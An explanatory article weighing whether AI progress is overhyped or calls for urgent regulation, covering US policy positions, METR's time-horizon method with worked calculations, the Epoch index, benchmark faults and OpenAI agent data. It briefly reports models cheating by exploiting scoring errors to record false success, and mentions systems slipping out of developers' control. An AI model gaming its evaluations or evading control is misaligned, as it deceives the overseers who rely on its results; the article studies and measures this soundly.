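# Is AI progress overhyped, or fast enough to need urgent regulation?

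## What is disputed, and who takes which side

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies build general-purpose models that write prose and computer code, solve mathematical problems and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. There are two competing views on how governments should treat these models. The overhype case is that companies and commentators exaggerate AI's present abilities, rate of progress or near-term effects. The urgency case is that AI's capabilities may soon grow so much that governments need binding rules before anyone has proven harm.

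As of early December 2026, US federal policy on AI relies heavily on companies' promises. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Donald Trump that provides for internal and external safety audits. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", the Associated Press reported in a story carried by WPXI. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would limit how fast companies may advance their models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, is "comparable to playing Russian roulette". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, thinks Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according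 to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Congress is about to change hands. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the new members sit from 3 January 2027, with several AI bills already in circulation. Voters seem to want something done. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", though the poll doesn't show whether they are right about the speed.

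### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about "AI hype" tend to mix four questions: what AI can do now, how fast that is changing, how dangerous it is, and when to legislate. The answers depend on each other less than they seem to. A technology can improve quickly and stay harmless, while a mediocre one can do damage if a hospital trusts it too much. Someone who expects slow progress may still want a law this year, because laws take a long time to pass or existing systems already hurt people.

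*The Three AI Pills*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), claims that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about future capabilities. It sorts people by whether they accept what AI can already do, whether they also expect it to do a lot more, and whether they expect it to do nearly everything better than humans within their lifetimes. This separates views on present and future ability well, but it works less well for views on danger. Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who now comments on AI, expects recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of their successors, which speed it up further) within a year. Yet in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate with Shapira, he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that somebody has to pay for every data center, so a market with many players will keep any one AI from taking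 control of the future. Shapira agrees with him about how much the technology is advancing but disagrees about nearly all of the consequences.

It is also possible to think AI is overhyped and still favor regulation. *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart* (2026), an opinion column in the local newspaper Random Lengths News, attributes the danger to AI's lack of intelligence, because firms have handed consequential decisions to systems that are often wrong. The column is weak evidence about what current models can do, but its position is coherent and leads to regulation without assuming rapid progress.

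### Who holds which view

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has long criticized the AI industry's claims. In April 2026 Fortune ran his column "9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)". In September Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes Marcus's reply that Coxon was "exaggerating what AI is likely to do anytime soon". Marcus did find Coxon's account of what people inside the laboratories think plausible.

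Marcus still supports regulation. He told the Senate in 2023 that the country needs an AI agency, and he repeated this in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), adding that a temporary pause of some years might be necessary. But he rejects a permanent American ban on research into superhuman AI, which he thinks would leave the United States behind. When the White House accord came out, he called self-regulation "not enough" (*Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, PBS News, 2026). A week later, he warned that the technology could lead to deaths (*AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, Moriarty, 2026).

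The linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington makes a slightly different objection, about who gets to count as an expert. She told the British magazine Prospect that she wants "many different kinds of expertise to counter the power being amassed by tech companies". Her complaint is about power and credulity, and she doesn't go as far as proposing a set of laws. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, goes further in the same article, arguing that rules built around a "future fantasy" distract from "governing the technology in front of us". He wants AI governed, but would start from different harms than Hinton does.

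Hinton and Amodei want rules because they expect fast progress. In September Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. Amodei's position has changed during the year. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he called transparency laws and chip export controls "not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, and by the end of November he had the outline of a statute. He still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

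This opens Amodei to criticism from both sides. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, responded that slowing down is not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company is winning that competition and asks why the industry should police itself at all. Others who warn of danger don't say what role law should play. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said in November that humanity may lose control of self-improving AI, and called on "the whole industry" to change course.

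Many people who resist rules are optimistic about the technology. Trump says that AI is transforming the economy and that the United States must not lose its lead over China. According to an opponent, Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, the investors David Sacks and Joe Lonsdale would rather let courts hold companies liable for damage than have regulators set standards in advance. Marcus wants both, and points out that litigation can take a decade. If this description is fair, Sacks and Lonsdale disagree with the case for urgent regulation mostly about timing. They would make companies pay after the harm, but the case for urgency is about harms that nobody can repair afterwards.

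Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, fits none of these groups. He considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. In an undated remark quoted by TVW, Washington State's public affairs broadcaster, he names "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger, because AI will mediate what people read and hear. In his view, a rule that left AI in the hands of a few approved companies would presumably make that danger worse.

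### Five terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest in early December, according to thezvi in *AI #197*. The models that fit this description change with every release, so a statute needs a firmer definition. California's SB 53 covers frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, a threshold that stays fixed unless the law is amended.

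A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. One example is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to measure reasoning similar to general intelligence.

A model's test result can depend on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and retries during the test. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex early in 2026 and noted that problems with the harness might have lowered the model's score, according to the newsletter *AI #157*.

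A task is verifiable if its result can be checked quickly and automatically. Writing a formal mathematical proof is verifiable because a program can test every line, but advising on whether two companies should merge is not, because the quality of the advice may not be clear for years.

A capability jump is a gain in ability much larger than expected from the earlier trend. For example, if the best score on a benchmark has risen by about five points with each new model, a forty-point gain from the next model would be a jump, but further five-point gains would not, however impressive the total became.

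### The argument for urgency, step by step

Written out as an argument, the urgency case has six steps. Sceptics have an objection to each.

1. **Measured ability is growing fast.** Benchmark scores have climbed steeply, and so has the length of the tasks that models can finish. Sceptics reply that such graphs can mislead and that market indicators are the better guide, which is the view of Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*.

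2. **The measurements reflect real ability.** A model that solves hard test problems in programming or law can, on this step, do much of the corresponding work. Sceptics answer that companies can tailor models to the tests and that a lawyer's job is not to sit bar exams, objections set out in CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, a primer for policymakers.

3. **Growth will continue or speed up.** More computing power has reliably produced more capable models, and AI now does part of the work of building its successors. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that any intelligent system solves some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, an argument quoted and disputed by Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

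4. **That growth brings serious danger.** More capable systems could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and could slip out of their developers' control. Sceptics think that takeover scenarios are far-fetched and draw attention away from harms already present.

5. **Waiting costs more than acting early.** Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time, Amodei argues, AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Sceptics object that lawmakers who cannot yet see the shape of a problem will write rules for the wrong one.

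6. **The proposed rule would help.** Amodei's outline includes risk assessments before training, independent tests with a government power to block unsafe models, evaluators inside the companies, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. McGarry (2026), in *AI Geniuses Are Decidedly Not Policy And Economic Geniuses*, follows Sacks in objecting that such a regime would shelter Anthropic's market share from competition, a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it was meant to govern.

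Someone can think each step in the case for urgent regulation is probably true and still doubt the case as a whole. Suppose she gives each of the four factual claims, from growth in measured ability to serious danger, an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all four are true is then about 41%, so she can reasonably say the case is more likely wrong than right. But it would be hard for her to argue that governments should ignore it, because a 41% chance of serious danger is high.

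The choice of rule also matters. Requiring companies to report serious incidents would burden them little even if progress stalled next year, so the case for it doesn't depend heavily on continued growth, whereas a permanent ban on superintelligence would sacrifice a great deal if the danger were imaginary. Even if the whole chain of argument failed, Marcus's and Stilgoe's reasons for regulation would be unaffected, because they start from systems already in use.

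### Wrong about speed, or wrong about direction

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams describes what he calls the superintelligence perspective as three predictions: that within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, that systems far beyond human ability will quickly follow, and that these systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. He distinguishes the direction of each prediction from its speed and scale, so a sceptic can accept the direction but reject the rest.

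Williams leans towards the sceptics because he thinks extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But he argues that the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual. The sceptics he considers responsible include Pinker, the AI policy writer Séb Krier, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for the thesis that AI is a "normal technology". He excludes people who deny abilities that models already have, or who confidently announce that current methods will soon stop producing progress.

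If the case for urgency is wrong about where AI is heading, a law against runaway AI addresses a problem that won't arise. If it is wrong only about how fast AI is getting there, the law is early, and the drawback is whatever harm it does in the years before it is needed.

A fair objection is that it is easy to predict the direction of change without predicting its speed. Someone who expects the change to take forty years can accept everything Williams claims about its direction and still think that a licensing law passed in 2027 would regulate the wrong machines. Williams replies that he knows of no conclusive sceptical argument. Slow change may be more likely, but sceptics have to allow that fast change is possible, and he thinks that possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

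## How the growth of AI capabilities is measured

The claim that AI is improving fast rests heavily on one chart. METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, plots the length of task that AI models can complete against their release dates, and the points climb steeply. Private philanthropies provide most of METR's funding, and the big AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), credits the chart with helping to set off calls for a slowdown from Senator Sanders and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

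METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development. Faisal (2026), using figures from The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the length of task the best models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

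The best models could do nearly all the tasks in METR's older test. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, the new version has more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer. Some of these require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and found none useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people.

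The result rests on only two tasks, and many human proposals would presumably also fail to be "useful to METR's researchers". Still, it fits with how companies train these models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens what worked, is most effective on verifiable tasks such as code and mathematics, and is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised and that he welcomed the more creative tests. The 3.6-month figure therefore describes progress mostly on verifiable tasks, and it is unclear how much of that progress carries over to other work.

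### How METR calculates a time horizon

Ordinary benchmarks measure long-run AI progress poorly. Models soon score close to 100% on each one, researchers move on to a harder one, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains this problem. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed human working time as a common scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the time that people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR calculates it in four steps.

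1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can score. The original set ran from single steps of 1 to 30 seconds up to research problems that give an expert eight hours to make progress. The version of January 2026 has 228 tasks.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (multiply the n times together and take the nth root), so one very slow attempt doesn't dominate the result.
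3. AI models attempt the same tasks, six runs for each, inside a harness that gives them tools. A program scores every run, and people review the runs in which a model may have cheated.
4. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is where that curve crosses 50%.

The curve in the last step is a logistic one, which Nguyen and Fithian write as:

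ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and p is the model's chance of completing it. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. A higher α means a more able model. Each doubling of the task's length subtracts β from the log-odds, so a higher β means that the model's chances fall more quickly as tasks get longer. The log-odds are zero when p is 50%, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

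The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for the time a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on every task at its horizon. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, METR looked at its runs on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

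### A worked example

METR first estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes with 50% success, but only 27 minutes with 80% success, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR has since revised these estimates, but the original two are enough to recover the whole curve relating success rate to task length.

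At 50% the odds are 1 to 1, and ln 1 = 0. At 80% they are 4 to 1, and ln 4 ≈ 1.386. The task length grows from 27 to 289 minutes between these points, a factor of 10.7, or 3.42 doublings. The slope is therefore

β = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.405

and α is 0.405 × log₂(289), or about 3.31. With this slope, every doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.405), which is about two-thirds. The odds have to shrink fourfold to go from 4 to 1 down to 1 to 1, and at two-thirds per doubling this takes 3.42 doublings. That's why the two horizons differ almost elevenfold. If each doubling halved the odds instead, two doublings would be enough and the horizons would differ only fourfold.

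With a slope this gentle, the chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer. The same curve gives Opus 4.5 a 43% chance of success on eight-hour tasks and 28% on 24-hour tasks. For its chance of success to reach 95%, tasks have to be as short as about two minutes, and for 99%, about seven seconds.

Numbers like these are behind one of Gary Marcus's main complaints. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, his response to the alarm over METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, Marcus calls 50% a low bar because the central problem with generative AI is that people can't rely on it. He's right that a five-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can be left alone with five hours of work. But the seven-second figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it extrapolates the curve far beyond the two points used to fit it. METR warns that measuring a real 99% horizon would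 require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to any broken ones.

The choice of success rate matters less to the dispute about speed. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so requiring a higher success rate shortens the measured time horizons without slowing their growth much. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, reports that the 80% horizon had reached four hours with Mythos Preview.

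The elevenfold gap may be partly noise, because METR's original method fits a separate slope for each model from limited data. Nguyen and Fithian compared this method with a version, first tried by METR, in which all models share one slope. The shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. It also makes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons the same for every model.

### From minutes to a working week

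Most of the figures below come from METR's January 2026 re-estimates of 14 models on its enlarged set of tasks. The figures for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 are METR estimates quoted by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Faisal reports the figure in the last row.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | METR's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
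| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | |
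| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so the January figures differ somewhat from its current ones. The order of magnitude isn't in doubt, but the growth rate depends on where the trend line starts and which tasks the test includes. The table below applies each of four published doubling times to a horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR's January tasks could reliably measure.

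| Doubling time | What it describes | Growth in a year | 16 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models from 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 3.3-fold | 52 hours |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, January 2026 tasks | 6.9-fold | 110 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, January 2026 tasks | 17-fold | 275 hours |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 10-fold | 161 hours |

The growth column is 2 raised to the number of doublings in a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives 3.33 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of 10. A doubling time of seven months gives 1.71 doublings, or a factor of 3.3. In 40-hour working weeks, the model goes from two days' work to four weeks' work in a year at the faster rate, and to a little over one week's work at the slower rate. After two years, it reaches about 1,600 hours (most of a working year) at the faster rate and 170 hours (about a month)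 at the slower rate.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days METR had already found in January for models since 2024, so the sequence of estimates from seven months to four to 3.6 doesn't show that progress keeps speeding up. The doubling time also depends on the tasks used. For models since 2023, METR's original tasks gave 165 days and its January tasks gave 131, though the models were largely the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the two sets of tasks probably differ a little in their mix of difficulty.

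Even so, a seven-month doubling time is hard to defend for recent models. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, and a little over nine months later Astra reached about 40 hours, a doubling roughly every three months. Even if Opus 4.5's horizon was about 12 hours, the top of METR's interval, the doubling time is still under six months. The comparison is rough, since the two estimates come from different task sets and Astra's also has a margin of error. But anyone who projects a seven-month doubling time from here has to argue that growth on these tasks is about to slow.

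### Where the method breaks

METR can only locate a model's 50% point if its test has tasks on both sides of it, including many that the model fails. That has become difficult. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its interval stretches from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein insisted he and his colleagues mean it when they call the measurement "extremely noisy". By May METR had added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update extends the range with longer tasks, but their human times are reportedly estimates too, so "a working week" is partly a judgement about how long people would have taken.

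The human times have problems too, even for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the tasks as having no usable timing, so an expert's estimate is used instead. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the people METR did time were a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR describes them as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They also started each task without prior context. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and Naam notes that someone who already knows the field might be up to ten times faster.

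These doubts affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. If every human time in the test were twice what it should be, every model's horizon would also be doubled, but the number of months between doublings would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. METR bases these times only on successful attempts, and including the failed ones raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every version. This is a blog post with public code, mostly written by AI, and not a reviewed paper, but the result is what one would expect mathematically.

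ErnestScribbler acknowledges that this check could miss one kind of error. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and the error would grow with difficulty instead of cancelling out. In that case, the horizon has probably been growing faster than the chart shows.

Some critics reject human time as a measure of difficulty altogether. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care that went into the tasks, one of which, writing code to match payments across currencies and time zones, takes an expert 23 hours 37 minutes on average. But they object to using such times to make a general claim about what AI can do in an hour or a day. Some things that people do quickly are hard for a model. Marcus later gave the example of watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot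 sensibly. Such cases are a good reason not to apply the horizon outside software. Within software, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time an expert needs strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

Nguyen and Fithian tested that relationship more closely by replacing the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, fitted to how difficulty for AI changes with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty rises fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a modest improvement to do 30-minute ones, while going from 30 minutes to five hours is a much bigger step, though both are tenfold increases in task length.

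This makes the older half of the chart weaker evidence of progress. Most of the climb from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to o1's 40 minutes falls within the flat stretch, so it looks more impressive than it was. The 89-day doubling time may have the same flaw, because its trend begins in 2024 with models such as GPT-4o, whose horizon was about six minutes. The flaw doesn't affect growth from one hour to a working week. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential trend itself.

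Cheating is harder to correct for. A model can sometimes get the scoring program to record a success without doing the task, for instance by exploiting an error in the scorer. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and several reviewers then decide how to score them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, that decision affected the result more than anything else. METR's estimate was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, which is well over a year of progress at a doubling every 3.6 months.

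The results also depend on the kind of work tested. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, they involve no other people or agents, and a mistake has severe consequences in only a few. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result rather than a program. It also found similar exponential trends outside software, though at very different levels. A working-week horizon is therefore compatible with OpenAI's claim that its agents complete only 46% of real research tasks unaided when the work would take a person two to four hours, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

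The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR measure, one with no pass mark. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI model would achieve the same improvement for the same money. The model is the better buy only below that budget. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models then worked from an already highly tuned version of the program, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. Newer models therefore did better here too, but the level they reached is far less striking than the time-horizon chart might suggest. One contest is limited evidence, and METR stresses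 that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines models' scores on many existing benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than building one set of tasks and measuring how long each takes a person.

The statistics come from item-response theory, which researchers also use to put reading tests on a common scale. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the numbers that best reproduce the known scores. Doing well on a benchmark that most other models fail raises a model's ability estimate a lot, whereas doing well on an easy one adds little. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared, as long as a chain of other models and benchmarks links them. When benchmarks become too easy, researchers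 can therefore add harder ones to the index and still compare new models with old ones.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's method is related to this one but bases its scale on how long tasks take humans. Epoch's index isn't tied to human time, so it can draw on many more kinds of test, but 150 points has no everyday meaning in the way that a four-hour task does. Flaws in the underlying benchmarks, including faulty questions, also affect the index.

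According to Epoch, the best score on its index has risen fairly steadily since 2024, by roughly 14 to 16 points a year. Marcus used the index to calm the reaction to Mythos Preview, which looked like a leap on METR's chart but was not far off Epoch's trend.

The two measures agree better than that episode suggests. Naam describes a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80% time horizon has come with a gain of about five points on Epoch's index. At 14 to 16 points a year, that makes about three doublings a year, or one every 3.8 to 4.3 months, which is close to METR's own recent figures. This isn't fully independent confirmation, because the rule comes from METR's data. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a similar conversion from Anthropic's internal index and got a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful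 available models, close to METR's updated estimate for Astra.

The same progress can look like a straight line on one chart and exponential growth on the other. A gain of fifteen points a year is a constant rate on Epoch's scale, but converted into hours it is an eightfold increase every year. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither picture is the true one, because nobody has a scale for AI capability on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, whether AI seems to be improving exponentially or steadily depends partly on the choice of units.

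That objection applies to confident sceptics as much as to alarmed readers of METR's chart, since the claim that progress is slowing down also needs a proper scale. It doesn't affect the simpler claim that in 2023 GPT-4 failed half the time at software tasks that take a person a few minutes, and that Astra now manages tasks that would take a skilled person new to the project about a week.

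## Whether high test scores mean useful work

The strongest technical argument that AI progress is overhyped is that the tasks in tests differ from much of the work people do. Lee points out that most benchmark tasks, like METR's, are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. At work, a task often depends on other tasks and other people. It may be unclear what needs doing, the goal can shift halfway through, and colleagues can disagree about whether the result is any good. Test designers mostly leave out work like that because it is hard to score automatically, so a high score may be little evidence that a model can do it.

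Reinforcement learning also favours checkable tasks, which adds to the problem. METR found that agents did better on the coding benchmark MirrorCode than on its own time-horizon tasks. According to *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, METR guessed that MirrorCode's precise specifications helped, or that companies were already training on similar tasks. If precise specifications explain the result, the ability is real but will weaken when instructions are vague. If training on similar tasks does, the ability may not carry over even to other tasks with clear instructions.

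### Faults in the tests

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard coding test. A model reads a real bug report from an open-source project and writes a fix, and test cases check whether the fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of the benchmark and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500) had test cases that reject correct solutions. They also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

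Bad test cases lower scores by rejecting correct solutions, while memorized fixes can raise them by letting a model pass without doing the work. Together, these two faults make the highest scores hard to interpret. A model that scores well above 84% must be passing some tests that reject correct solutions, which it could do by reproducing the original fixes from memory.

Another problem is that many AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests are not good enough for maintainers to merge into their projects' main code, according to a March 2026 METR note listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). OpenAI has also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind.

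A score can also depend heavily on the harness. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's reasoning test, consists of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model retains during a long task.

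The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals. The higher one may be closer to what customers get, if OpenAI builds the same features into its products. OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the test is true only of the higher score. But even the lower score counts against the view that AI progress is overhyped, because the best model scored only 0.5% when the test came out in March.

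### What agents do at OpenAI

Records of actual work are better evidence about messy tasks than any of these tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents, which are models that write and run code over many steps. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

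Success varies greatly with the kind of work. Two of the figures below come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the rest come from OpenAI's own summary.

| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
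| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models for users | 25% |

This variation makes the rise from 23% to 46% harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Suppose, for example, that researchers delegated only two kinds of work, monitoring and code for running models, and that the success rates in the table never changed. If monitoring rose from a tenth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

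The shift could also go the other way, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder problems. The overall rate would then understate the improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report that began the series, gives some support for this, as researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. METR avoids the problem by giving every model the same tasks.

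For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had done what the researcher asked in each session, and excluded sessions where the outcome was uncertain. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The September and November figures therefore don't form a single series, because only the November figures measure what agents complete on their own.

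An agent that fails on half its tasks can still be worth having. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These choices were hypothetical, and the researchers work for the company that sells the agents. But TechRadar reports that the agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

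Changes in behaviour are more persuasive than the survey. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal channel for technical help have also fallen, and OpenAI doesn't think people just moved to another channel. Troubleshooting is messy, unplanned work, so these changes count against the view that AI is useful only on clean test problems.

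### Do the famous charts mislead?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses OpenAI's data and a similar chart from Google to argue that time-horizon charts are badly misleading about real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes a generous adjustment for vague requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. The corresponding estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times higher. Naam also claims the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predict.

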